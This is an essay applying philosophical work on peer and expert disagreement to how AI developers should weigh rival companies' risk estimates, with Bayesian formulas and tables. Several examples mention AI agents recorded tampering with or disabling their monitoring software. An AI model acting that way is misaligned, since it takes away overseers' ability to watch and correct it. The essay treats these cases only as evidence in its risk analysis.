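When you give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of you is right. That rules out the outcomes in which both are right or both are wrong, and leaves two with a chance of 0.16 each. You are right in one of them, so the chance that you are right is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. In general,

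P(you are right | you disagree) = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)],

where the upright bar means "given that".

When two equally accurate judges disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, however accurate they are. Two judges who are each right 99% of the time will disagree on only about 2% of questions, but on those questions each is as likely to be wrong as the other. A developer with an accuracy of 0.8 has a 73% chance of being right when it disagrees with one whose accuracy is 0.6, but only a 31% chance if the other's accuracy is 0.9. Some philosophers hold that in a disagreement with a superior, the superior's opinion should replace your own reasons, a view called preemption.

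The result depends on the starting probability. If yes starts with only a 10% chance, the opposing opinions of two peers cancel out and leave it at 10%, which favours whoever said no. Two developers could therefore both accept the formula and still disagree because they started with different views of how dangerous new technologies usually are.

Developers hire from one another and read the same papers, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. This makes a small difference in accuracy matter more when they disagree, because shared mistakes don't produce disagreements. If your accuracy is 0.8, your rival's is 0.7, and your errors are independent, you have a 63% chance of being right in a disagreement. But if you are both right 65% of the time, you alone are right 15% of the time and your rival alone 5%, which raises your chance to 75%. If you and your rival are equally accurate,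 your chance is 50% whether or not you share errors.

The formula also treats your own opinion as the reading of an instrument with a certain error rate. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, asks whether you should regard yourself this way. If so, it seems you cannot trust your own conviction over someone else's unless you already had reason to think yourself more reliable. White suggests, using a probabilistic argument, that this predicament may be less bad than it seems. But the comparison is appealing because, if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, it would be silly to believe one just because you are holding it.

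Two peers who give each other's views equal weight should sometimes end up more confident than either was alone, rather than settle on the average. Christensen imagines having a credence of 0.92 in a claim, after allowing for the possibility of a mistake, and then learning that a peer has reached 0.91. The average is slightly lower than 0.92, but he should become more confident, because her near agreement is evidence that he did not make a mistake. The effect is larger when the peers have separate evidence. Suppose two developers each start at even odds, run different tests and arrive at odds of 4 to 1, a credence of 0.8. If the tests are independent, together they support odds of 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94.

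### Ten disputes that nobody has settled

Elga's main argument is that giving its own opinion even a little extra weight leads a developer to an absurd conclusion. Suppose two developers begin as peers and disagree about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular safeguard would stop a determined attacker. Nobody has tested any of the safeguards. In each dispute, one developer gives itself a 60% chance of being right. It should then expect to have been right in six disputes and its rival in only four, so it concludes that it is the better judge. This is absurd because the developer has checked no outcomes and has only compared its answers with its rival's and assumed that its own were usually correct.

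The more often the two disagree, the surer the developer becomes that it has usually been right. If the disputes are independent, a 60% chance of being right in each gives it a 63% chance of having been right in most of the ten. After 100 disputes, the figure is about 97%. The rival can do the same calculation and become just as sure of itself. In Elga's original example, two friends judge a long series of horse races without ever hearing the results. He calls this way of gaining confidence *bootstrapping*. To avoid it, the developer has to give itself a 50% chance of being right in each dispute, unless it had some earlier reason to think itself the better judge.

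### When both companies have the same evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, agrees that it is absurd to give your own opinion extra weight automatically, but rejects the equal weight view. In his first case, two peers share evidence that supports a credence of 0.2 in a claim. One has that credence and the other has 0.8. On the equal weight view, Kelly says, both should move to 0.5, so what they should believe depends only on their two opinions and no longer on the original evidence. In his second case, the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. It is hard to see how meeting someone who made a similar mistake could make 0.8 reasonable.

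On Kelly's *total evidence view*, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the fact that your peer read it differently. In the first case the two opinions pull in opposite directions, but the original evidence still supports a low credence, so the reasonable answer lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Kelly stops short of the steadfast view. He describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, all of whom independently declare it unsound. The proof is correct, but the mathematician should still become less certain of it. Kelly concludes that even the first colleague's doubt must count for something.

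Elga's bootstrapping argument does not count against this view, because Kelly recommends no fixed percentage. You should sometimes think your peer is probably wrong and sometimes that you are. Kelly also thinks Elga makes it too hard to change your mind about a peer. Someone may seem sensible at the first meeting of a seminar and then spend the term defending weak arguments and failing to answer objections. By the end you may reasonably stop regarding them as your peer, even though your only evidence comes from questions you disagree on.

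But as Kelly acknowledges, a dogmatic person who fails to see the merit of good arguments may have exactly the same experience. This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to use the total evidence view as a guide. Suppose two developers read the same record of agents tampering with their monitors, and only one sees how worrying it is. On Kelly's view, that developer should revise its opinion less than the other. But the other will also believe it has read the record correctly, and may have a financial reason to believe so.

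Christensen replies to Kelly that conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion, and was never meant to repair every earlier mistake. The peers who settle on 0.8 have responded properly to each other, but their credence is still unreasonable because they misread the original evidence. He adds that your own opinion is not further evidence for you in the way your friend's is. If you work out that the answer is 43, it would be odd to then treat the fact that you got 43 as another reason to believe it.

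Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, thinks this last point helps Kelly. If your own opinion does not count, the person who read the evidence correctly has to weigh it against a peer's contrary opinion, and the two may not balance. For the person who misread the evidence, both it and the peer's opinion count against their conclusion, so the two don't need to be weighed against each other.

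Kelly and Weatherson seem right that two companies cannot make a credence reasonable just by agreeing on it. But neither gives a company a way to tell, from its own perspective, that it has read the evidence better. Until it has one, 50% is the safer estimate of its chance of being right, and the sensible next step is for both companies to review the evidence and find where their readings differ.

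### Secret test results

In practice, two AI developers seldom have the same evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen has used private evidence to defend the steadfast view. You may have an insight that you cannot put into words, and your peer might agree with you if she had it too, so her disagreement need not mean that you have made a mistake. AI companies could make a similar argument about results they keep secret. For example, before Anthropic published what Mythos could do, a rival's lack of concern about hacking would have given Anthropic's staff little reason to change their minds.

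The philosopher Richard Feldman replied that the other side has private evidence as well. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window at a college quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other seems to see nobody. Neither can share their visual experience, but both should become much less sure of what they saw. Private evidence favours you only if you have some special reason, other than its being yours, to think it is better than the other side's. The cautious developer knows about its own alarming test results, but it does not know how many reassuring results its rival has.

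Secrecy can make disagreement more significant. As Weatherson points out, if you and a peer might have different evidence, her disagreement is a sign that she has evidence against your view. Suppose the cautious developer's secret tests favour "dangerous" over "safe" by 4 to 1, and the rival's favour "safe" by 4 to 1. If the tests are independent and equally trustworthy, and both companies started at even odds, the pooled results leave them at 0.5. Kelly also accepts this kind of compromise. He agrees that two spectators who see different horses win a close race should suspend judgment, because each has gained new evidence from the other. So his dispute with the equal weight view matters less when companies keep more of their evidence secret.

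A company can still have a special reason to trust its private evidence more. It may know that it ran a hundred times as many tests, or that only its own model is powerful enough to show the behaviour in question. These reasons satisfy Independence because they concern how much each side has seen, and they would hold whichever answer the tests supported. A developer can usually show a test result to an outside evaluator, unlike an insight that nobody can put into words, so it has a weak excuse for standing firm if it appeals to secret results but refuses to show them to anyone.

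### Would anyone be left with convictions?

If peers should move so far towards each other, it seems that you should suspend judgment about almost everything that intelligent people dispute, including politics, religion and most of philosophy. Elga calls this the problem of *spinelessness*. He answers that people in large disputes seldom regard their opponents as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed related questions, such as whether humans have souls and whether rights have an important place in the correct theory of ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of them. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it and need not give Beth's opinion equal weight. Amodei and Zuckerberg could say the same about each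 other, since their dispute over slowing down is also tied to other questions on which they disagree.

An obvious objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions, since Beth disputes those too. Perhaps she should treat them all as one question and ask how good a judge Beth is of that. Elga replies that she cannot, because once she sets aside her views on souls, rights and everything connected with them, she has too little left to form any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. She may still know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematicians are good judges of ethics is also in dispute. The equal weight view then gives no definite advice.

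This lets Ann keep her convictions, but it also means that people will mostly give weight to those who already agree with them. Two camps of AI developers could ignore each other on the question where a mistake would do the most harm. Elga insists that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that when people disagree about only a few related questions, his view requires them to change their opinions much more than most of us do. AI developers seem closer to that case than to Ann and Beth's. They share a great deal of technical knowledge, and later events will test many of the forecasts they disagree about, so they have more common ground for judging one another.

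Large numbers of supporters do not settle the matter either. Elga accepts that if 99 peers independently reach an answer different from yours, you should become extremely confident that they are right. Kelly stresses the word "independently" and cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that most people of his generation who studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about language, while most who studied at Harvard rejected it. The students had presumably picked up their teachers' views, so counting each student's opinion separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence. Likewise, the opinions of a thousand employees who joined a company because they shared its founders' fears or optimism are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

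A company can preserve this sort of independence more easily if it keeps the estimate its own analysis supports separate from the one it holds after hearing from others. Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, argues that there is one sense in which you should suspend belief when peers disagree and another in which you should keep your original belief. You should take account of other people's opinions if you want to believe what is most probably true, but not if you want to base your belief only on the objective evidence and arguments. The cautious developer could report that its own analysis supports 0.7 and that it holds 0.5 after hearing from its rival. If it published only the 0.5, a third company might combine that figure with the rival's 0.3 and count the rival's opinion twice.

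### Disagreement about the equal weight view

Philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself. Weatherson argues that anyone who accepts the view should lose confidence in it, since some of its opponents are as able and well informed as its defenders. He thinks this makes its advice incoherent, because you would have to be certain of the view to follow it fully.

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, works through the problem with two philosophers, Connie and Steadman. Connie is almost certain that peers should conciliate. Steadman, whom she regards as a peer, is equally certain that they should not, so she drops to about 0.5. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have ignored him, which suggests going back up to about 0.75. At 0.75 she again has more reason to conciliate, so she comes down to about 0.62, and her confidence eventually settles at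 about two thirds. Christensen does not think this rescues her reasoning, which is strange in that the more she believes in conciliation, the more it lowers her confidence in it. He traces the trouble to an added assumption, that she should average the confidence levels that rival rules recommend, weighting each by how likely the rule is to be correct. Conciliation alone requires only that she become less sure.

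The puzzle gives a developer little reason to ignore its peers, because it can accept that disagreement is evidence of error without being certain of any exact rule for responding to it. A more practical difficulty arises if only one side conciliates. When the cautious developer moves from 0.7 to 0.5 and its rival stays at 0.3, their average credence falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although nobody has discovered anything new about the danger. If only the rival had moved to 0.5, the average would have risen to 0.6. An industry in which only some companies conciliate will drift towards the opinions of those that don't.

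### When you do not know how good the other judge is

Most developers do not know whether a rival is their peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to disagreeing with a neighbour about whether property taxes will rise. You may know that you are cleverer than she is but not know how closely she follows local politics. The Encyclopedia suggests responding as you would to a peer, by analogy with weight. Two people hardly ever weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell who is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if they did, such as who sits on which side of a small boat.

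The formula supports this advice under one condition. Suppose a developer has an accuracy of 0.75 and thinks its rival is equally likely to be a strong judge, with an accuracy of 0.9, or a weak one, with an accuracy of 0.6. Imagine 400 questions, half with a strong rival and half with a weak one.

| Rival's accuracy | Questions | Disagreements | Developer right in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 60 | 15 |
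| 0.6 | 200 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 150 | 75 |

The developer is right in 75 of the 150 disagreements, or half. It would get the same answer if it knew the rival's accuracy was 0.75, the average of 0.9 and 0.6. Only the average, or *expected value*, of *b* matters for a single dispute, because the chance of each outcome changes linearly with *b*. The possibilities that the rival is much better and much worse offset each other.

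When two developers disagree, each has an even chance of being right only if the rival's expected accuracy equals its own. Knowing nothing about the rival doesn't guarantee this. If a developer with an accuracy of 0.75 had good reason to expect 0.65 from a typical AI company, it could give itself a 62% chance of being right against an unknown rival. A developer could also misjudge its own accuracy. If it assumes 0.85 when the true figure is 0.75, it will give itself a 65% chance of being right against an equally accurate rival. Experiments on how people rank themselves give it reason to check its estimate of its own accuracy.

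Disagreement should also lower the developer's estimate of its rival. Before the two compared answers, the chance that the rival was the stronger judge was 0.5. Only 60 of the 150 disagreements in the table involve a strong rival, so the chance falls to 0.4 after a disagreement. This is because someone who is usually right will disagree more often with a weak judge than with a strong one. If the two had agreed, the chance would have risen to 0.56.

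This small demotion doesn't breach Independence, even though the developer thinks less of its rival because they disagree. The calculation uses only the fact that the two answers differ and what the developer already knew about each side's accuracy, not the developer's reasons for its answer. The result would be the same if the two companies had swapped answers. The demotion also gives the developer no extra confidence in this dispute, because the 50% already takes it into account. Lowering the estimate of the rival and then applying the formula again to the same disagreement would count that disagreement twice.

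The lower estimate carries over to the next dispute. The rival's expected accuracy is now 0.72, so if the two disagree again, the developer's chance of being right rises to about 54%. This differs from bootstrapping only if the developer has solid evidence, such as a record of checked predictions, that its own accuracy is 0.75. It may instead be as unsure of itself as of its rival, with each equally likely to have an accuracy of 0.9 or 0.6. If so, the first disagreement lowers each company's chance of having the higher accuracy from 0.5 to 0.4, and the developer still has a 50% chance of being right in the next dispute.

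## Disagreeing with a superior

Most of the philosophical literature on disagreement is about peers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but AI companies are so unequal that disagreements with a superior matter at least as much. When a better judge disagrees with you, you should usually move most of the way towards their answer. Philosophers disagree about whether you should ever adopt it completely, and about what to do with your own reasons once you know the superior's opinion. A frontier developer nearly always has some reasons of its own, such as tests that nobody else has run, so it has to decide whether to keep using them.

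### Experts and gurus

Elga turns complete deference into a rule. If you trust his weather forecaster completely, you give rain a 60% chance whenever she does, and you follow her just as readily to any other figure. He calls someone you treat in this way an *expert*, which is a much narrower use of the word than the everyday one. Let P stand for your credences, P′ for the credences your adviser may turn out to have, and H for any claim in her field. You treat her as an expert if

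P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H).

The left side is your credence in H conditional on her credences being P′, and the right side is her credence in H.

If you still trust her judgment but know something she doesn't, such as the secret cloud seeding, you should treat her as a *guru* instead. Where X is your extra information,

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

You then adopt the credence she would have if she learned X.

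Suppose a stronger developer has a credence of 0.3 that a certain safeguard will hold against determined attackers. Your smaller company hired a team of skilled hackers to break the same safeguard and they failed, but the stronger developer doesn't know this. It would think this result four times as likely if the safeguard is sound as if it is not. Its credence of 0.3 equals odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying by four gives 12 to 7, so its informed credence would be 12/19, or about 0.63. Under the expert rule you would adopt 0.3, and under the guru rule 0.63. If you follow the guru rule, you expect the safeguard to hold although the stronger developer expects it to fail, without ever trusting your own judgment over the stronger developer's.

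The four-to-one figure has to reflect how the stronger developer would weigh the result. Your own staff might be impressed by the hackers' failure and count it as 20 to 1, which would raise the credence to 0.90. The stronger developer might know that such teams usually give up after a week and count it as only 1.5 to 1, which would give 0.39. The surest way to learn how it would weigh the result is to tell it what happened. If you want to keep the test secret, you could ask instead what it would think if a competent team had tried and failed.

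Elga applies the same rules to your own future opinions. According to a principle called Reflection, you should treat your future self as an expert, so if you know that tomorrow you will think rain has a 25% chance, you should think so now. A developer halfway through a series of tests has a superior in its future self, which will have all the results in a month. If its managers already know that the results will alarm them, they should be alarmed now. But your future self can also have bad judgment. In an example Elga borrows from Christensen, Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and certain that he is fit to drive, but he should not believe that now. Executives who expect to feel more relaxed about a model just before its launch should ask whether they will have learned anything by then or will only be more eager to sell it.

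### Why complete deference is rarely right

Elga thinks you should hardly ever treat a real person as an expert or a guru, because doing so commits you to following their judgment whatever it is. You will believe your forecaster if she predicts snow, but if she predicts that it will rain eggplants, you will conclude that she has gone crazy. In practice, you accept an adviser's opinions only within a certain range and discount anything outside it. You might accept a stronger developer's credence of 0.3 or 0.6 that a safeguard will hold, but if it gave 0.9999, you would begin to wonder how it got that figure.

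Elga credits a second reason to the philosopher Peter Railton. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve your complete trust, because you cannot be certain that you have picked a good one. Suppose you are 80% sure that a rival is the superior you take it for. If it is, you would adopt its credence of 0.95, and if it is not, you would ignore it and stay at 0.5. Provided the 0.95 itself does not change your opinion of the rival, your credence should be

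0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86.

You could also be right that the rival is generally your superior but wrong to assume it is on this question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) distinguishes expertise from authority on a particular question, which depends on how well founded the expert's belief about that question is. A company with the best safety researchers in the industry may have considered this safeguard only briefly.

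### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's directive replaces your own reasons for acting. Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. If you stop because the law requires it, you don't also consider how rushed you are or what the fine would be. You still have those reasons, but you don't use them. On this view, called preemption, a superior's opinion that a safeguard will fail becomes your only reason for believing that it will, and you set aside your own arguments for and against. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with thinking for yourself, and can even result from it, because you judge for yourself that someone else is more likely to find the truth.

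Raz argues mainly from track records. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do on some range of questions, and you make up your own mind each time but give its answer some extra weight. You will be wrong only as often as the authority is when the extra weight brings you to agree with it, but you will make as many mistakes as before when you still go against it. So you would do best to follow it every time. Zagzebski supports this with an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green 75% of the time and red 25%, so on average they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

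Lackey replies that you could get the same results as the rats while still counting your own reasons, if the authority's opinion outweighed them every time. Suppose a superior is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. With independent errors, the formula for two parties who disagree gives the superior a 79% chance of being right. If you weigh the two opinions, you will therefore side with the superior in every such dispute and get as many answers right as you would under preemption. The only difference is that you will be 79% confident in the superior's answer if you weigh and 90% confident if you preempt.

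Which figure is correct depends on where your opinion came from. If you and the superior reach your answers from separate evidence, you will disagree on 340 out of 1,000 questions, and the superior will be right on 270 of those. Now suppose you have read only a summary of test results that the superior has read in full, and you know nothing else about the matter. Your answer is then theirs with noise added. If you match the superior 75% of the time, whether or not they are right, you will still be right on 70% of questions overall, but your disagreement will no longer be evidence that they have made a mistake.

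| Your evidence | When you disagree, the superior is right in | When you agree, the superior is right in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the superior's | 270 of 340 (79%) | 630 of 660 (95%) |
| Part of the superior's | 225 of 250 (90%) | 675 of 750 (90%) |

Preemption gives the right credence when the superior already has everything your opinion is based on, and weighing gives it when your evidence is separate. If you preempt when your evidence is separate, you will be too confident when the two of you disagree and not confident enough when you agree. A developer can often tell which case it is in. A better-placed rival has probably read the published papers the developer relies on, but it probably hasn't seen the results of the developer's own tests.

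A weaker judge, however, can also catch a stronger one's mistakes. If a superior's mistakes are mostly errors in calculation, you have some reason to suspect one when a second person works through the same figures and gets a different answer, even without new evidence. Preemption therefore also requires that the superior has handled the shared evidence properly, or at least that you would be no help in finding the mistakes. Lackey adds that people who sometimes know an authority is wrong will do better to make exceptions than to follow it every time. For example, a developer that has watched a safeguard fail should not believe a superior who is sure it has never failed.

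### Preemption as a defeated reason

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend preemption by appealing to this overlap in evidence. They argue that learning what an authority believes typically gives you a reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of your own evidence. That gives you an *undercutting defeater*, which is a reason to stop relying on some piece of evidence rather than an opposing reason to weigh against it. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, gives the example of widgets that look red. Once a trustworthy colleague tells you that a red lamp is shining on them, you can no longer judge their colour by how they look, however vivid it is, and looking again doesn't help.

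Grundmann argues that if you add your own evidence to an expert's opinion, you will end up with a credence at least slightly different from hers. But if she has already taken that evidence into account, your new credence is most likely worse. For instance, you may have counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a published test favours "dangerous" over "safe" by 3 to 1, and a superior has used it, along with other evidence, to arrive at odds of 6 to 1. If you multiply by three again because you have read the test too, you get 18 to 1, even though your reading added no new evidence.

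The argument works only under three conditions. You must have no reason to think that you have relevant evidence the expert lacks, that her judgment rests on considerations from outside her field, or that the same evidence allows more than one equally reasonable answer. Grundmann thinks laypeople and experts usually meet all three, but two AI developers seldom would, because each has test results the other has not seen, a forecast of catastrophe depends on politics as well as engineering, and careful people can reasonably start from different views of how dangerous new technology is. Grundmann accepts that near-equals who are still debating a question usually have some evidence and arguments they have not shared, so preemption does not fully apply to them. On his view, evidence the expert has not considered still counts, so he could agree with Elga about the safeguard, where the hackers'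 failure raised the credence from 0.3 to 0.63.

Lackey's best-known objection is that preemption leaves you no way to reject an authority's outrageous claims. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, she has no grounds left for rejecting the claim. Grundmann answers that the pastor's word replaces only the reasons that belong to his field. She can still notice that most other moral authorities disagree, that he has contradicted himself, or that his claim conflicts with what is known in other fields. Similarly, a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour can notice that she has never heard of anyone else taking so many. Grundmann admits that in a community cut off from all other doctors, it might be rational for her to believe the doctor. Grundmann finds this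 tolerable because many true things that experts believe also seem absurd to outsiders. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, yet about 85% of people keep their first choice. An AI company whose staff find a rival's alarm ridiculous might be making the same kind of mistake.

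Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that experts have usually already considered your reasons. He retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he may have had good reasons that the instructor didn't know about. Jäger also reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that your own reason for a claim, combined with learning that an authority believes it, supports the claim better than the authority's opinion alone. This holds in the first row of the table, where agreement raises the chance that the superior is right to 95%, but not in the second, where the chance stays at 90%.

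In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey raises the further problem that some experts abuse the trust others place in them. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption against some of the objections. *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, by Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, argues that preemption is false given some reasonable assumptions about reliability. The fullest defence so far is Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), which replies to the ten most common objections.

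Weighing seems the better general policy for AI developers, with preemption as the special case in which a superior has already made good use of everything you know. Lackey points out a practical danger in relying entirely on an authority. People who do so have no need to gather their own evidence, so they have very little to fall back on if they lose faith in the authority. A developer that closed its testing team because a rival had a better one would be in this position, and the industry would also lose an independent source of evidence.

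### A dozen dissenters against 2,200

Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, argues that you don't always have to become less confident when a superior disagrees with you. Suppose you believe a claim on your own evidence, then see a representative poll of 2,300 people, all of them your superiors on the question. In the poll, 2,200 agree with you, 50 disagree and 50 have withheld judgment after much thought. Later you meet a dozen more superiors, who know about the poll and still think you are wrong. Frances argues that you can reasonably keep your confidence where it was, or change it very slightly. Either the dozen have made a mistake, or about 96% of the superiors in the poll have, or the dozen are far better informed than everyone else. Unless you have some evidence that the dozen are better informed, it is much more likely that they have made a mistake.

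He makes the same point on a smaller scale with an arithmetic example. You and 199 other people each add up a list of two-digit numbers, and 192 of you get 540. Your best friend, who is obviously better at arithmetic than you, gets 530 and sticks to it after seeing everyone else's answers. You can still think he made a mistake.

These cases refute the simple rule that a superior's dissent should always lower your confidence, but they are weaker evidence against conciliation. If you add the dozen to the poll, the share of superiors who agree with you falls only from 95.7% to 95.2%, so someone who took account of every opinion would hardly change their confidence either. Frances's verdict also depends on the 2,200 having thought about the question for themselves. No AI developer has anything like 2,200 superiors, and if a developer has three better-placed rivals, one dissenter among them is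 a third of the best available opinion.

Frances would give the opposite advice if 96% of the superiors in the poll had disagreed with you. They probably have all your evidence and more, and the extra evidence must be strong if it has convinced nearly all of them. You can infer that there is strong evidence against your belief even if you don't know what it is. Missing evidence is the first of his four explanations for a superior's disagreement. The others are that you may have failed to appreciate the evidence you have, made an error in reasoning, or begun from faulty starting points. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe might not know about a rival's tests, might have overlooked a pattern in its own records, might have miscalculated a failure rate, or might demand too much proof before believing in a danger.

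Frances illustrates the last explanation with a jury. You would convict the butler, but two other jurors, one a peer and one a superior, would acquit him. After hours of discussion, you find that all three of you have the same evidence and have made no mistakes in reasoning. You disagree only because they care more about avoiding false beliefs, while you care more about not missing true ones. Frances is not sure what you should do in that case.

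He combines these ideas in the *Disagreement Principle*. When you learn that a peer or superior disagrees with you, you should give up your belief, or become much less confident in it, if and only if this gives you evidence that is

- significant for you,
- new to you, and
- a strong sign that you have made an error in reasoning, that one of your starting points is faulty, or that there is strong evidence against your belief which you lack or have not properly appreciated.

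Frances uses "significant" to mean at least comparable in force to the evidence you already have. If you have seen 400,000 swans and all of them were white, another 1,000 white swans make almost no difference, though they would be strong evidence to someone who had never seen a swan. The dozen dissenters are not significant because you already know about the 2,200. Evidence can also be old: if you were already certain that some people as capable as you would disagree, you learn nothing by meeting one of them. Frances expects his principle to be false in some detail, but it gives a developer useful questions to ask.

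### When a better-placed rival will not publish

Suppose your company has a credence of 0.2 that training the next generation at the present pace carries at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. A rival with more powerful models and a larger safety team announces a credence of 0.8, because of test results it refuses to publish. By Frances's principle, your response should depend partly on what you knew before. If the rival has been warning of catastrophe for years, another warning adds little evidence, but if it was unconcerned last month, it has probably found something. Its alarm will matter much more to you if you have run only a few tests on a weaker model than if you have run the same tests on an equally powerful model and found nothing.

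You also need to know why the rival disagrees. It says it has evidence you lack, but its staff may simply have been more worried than yours from the start. The rival could help you tell which, without revealing any secrets, by announcing its credence before it saw the results. If it moved from 0.3 to 0.8, its odds rose from 3:7 to 4:1, so it must think the results favour danger by a factor of about 9. Applying that factor to your own credence of 0.2, or odds of 1:4, raises it to 0.7. But if the rival moved only from 0.7 to 0.8, the factor is about 1.7, and your credence should rise only to 0.3.

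This calculation lets you learn from the rival's results without adopting its starting point. If you think its starting point was also better than yours, you should move further towards 0.8. You should move less if you doubt its honesty or its reading of the results. You should also move less if its secret tests found the same things as your own, because you would otherwise count some of the evidence twice.

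Even if you come to share the rival's alarm, you will find it hard to persuade anyone else. Lackey describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer because a competent colleague has told her so. Matilda has not seen the test results or had time to ask about them. She may well know that the diagnosis is correct, but Lackey thinks she should not simply assert it as his doctor, because she cannot answer questions about it. Your executives would be in the same position if they told a regulator that the next models were dangerous because a rival had secret evidence. They could say they believed the rival, but they would have to add that they could not explain why it was right.

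### Alarm and reassurance

The two-party formula assumes that a judge is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, but this is seldom true of tests for danger. If a developer records one of its agents disabling monitoring software, the developer knows that the agent can do so, but a thousand runs without such an incident don't show that it can't. So a superior's warning may deserve much more deference than its reassurance.

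Suppose your credence is 0.3 that the next models will be able to disable their monitors, and a better-placed rival has tested for this. A reluctant rival, which raises the alarm only when it has clear proof, will miss many real dangers but seldom raise a false alarm. A nervous rival will miss very few dangers but will often raise false alarms. The table shows what your credence should become in each case.

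| Rival | Raises the alarm if the danger is real | Raises the alarm if it is not | Your credence after alarm | Your credence after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 60% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| Nervous | 95% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |

A reluctant rival's alarm should make you much more worried, but its reassurance should only halve your credence that there is a danger. A nervous rival's alarm should move you much less, but its reassurance should move you a lot, because it would almost certainly have been alarmed if there had been anything to find. Warnings therefore don't automatically deserve more deference than reassurances. Before deferring to a warning, you should ask how often the rival has raised a false alarm, and before deferring to a reassurance, how thoroughly it looked. The harm each mistake would do also matters, but it affects whether you should defer in action, not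 in belief. You may fully accept the reluctant rival's reassurance and still think that a 0.15 credence in danger is too high to go ahead.

A financial interest can make a company slower or quicker to conclude that a model is dangerous. A developer with a model to sell will usually be slow to reach that conclusion, so its alarm about its own model deserves more weight than its reassurance. The opposite may hold when it warns about a competitor's model or calls for rules that would burden its competitors more than itself.

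Secrecy is also easier to excuse for alarming results than for reassuring ones. A full account of how an agent disabled its monitor could help someone else do the same, but publishing that 10,000 attempts failed is usually less risky. The developer might still want to hide how its safeguards work, but it could describe the tests without revealing that. A superior that says secret results show its model is safe, but won't let even an outside evaluator see them, deserves much less deference than it would if it published them.

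## When weaker developers disagree with a stronger one

*Inferior Disagreement* (Priest, 2015) argues that you often aren't free to ignore people who know less than you, because they can still be right when you are wrong. On this view, a developer often shouldn't ignore weaker rivals who call a release dangerous, even if it is right to think itself the best judge of that release.

### Competent and incompetent inferiors

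Priest calls an inferior *competent* in a subject if they are more likely to form true beliefs about it than false ones. Suppose a developer has no opinion about whether a safeguard will hold, and a weaker rival that is right 70% of the time predicts that it will fail. This prediction gives the developer some reason to expect failure. Priest thinks it would be arbitrary to ignore the same prediction just because the developer had already concluded that the safeguard would hold, though an inferior's prediction should usually count for less than a peer's.

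Priest divides incompetent inferiors into two kinds. An *inadequate* inferior is as likely to be wrong as right, through ignorance or indifference to the truth. She includes many television pundits in this group and compares their forecasts to coin flips, so you learn nothing from whether they agree with you. A *malicious* inferior is wrong more often than right, usually because of bias rather than ill will. You should become more confident when they disagree with you and less confident when they agree. For example, if you vaguely remember hearing that rabid zebras killed two zookeepers, and then find the story in the satirical newspaper The Onion, you should doubt it.

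The two-party formula gives the same pattern. Suppose a developer with an accuracy of 0.85 calls a release safe and the formula's assumptions hold, including even starting odds and independent errors.

| Weaker developer's accuracy | Priest's term | Credence in "safe" if it says "unsafe" | Credence in "safe" if it says "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Competent | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | Inadequate | 0.85 | 0.85 |
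| 0.3 | Malicious | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Few developers will belong in the bottom row. To be wrong 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a company would have to track the truth as closely as one that is right 70% of the time, and then say the opposite. A company with a financial interest is more likely to give the same answer whatever the facts are.

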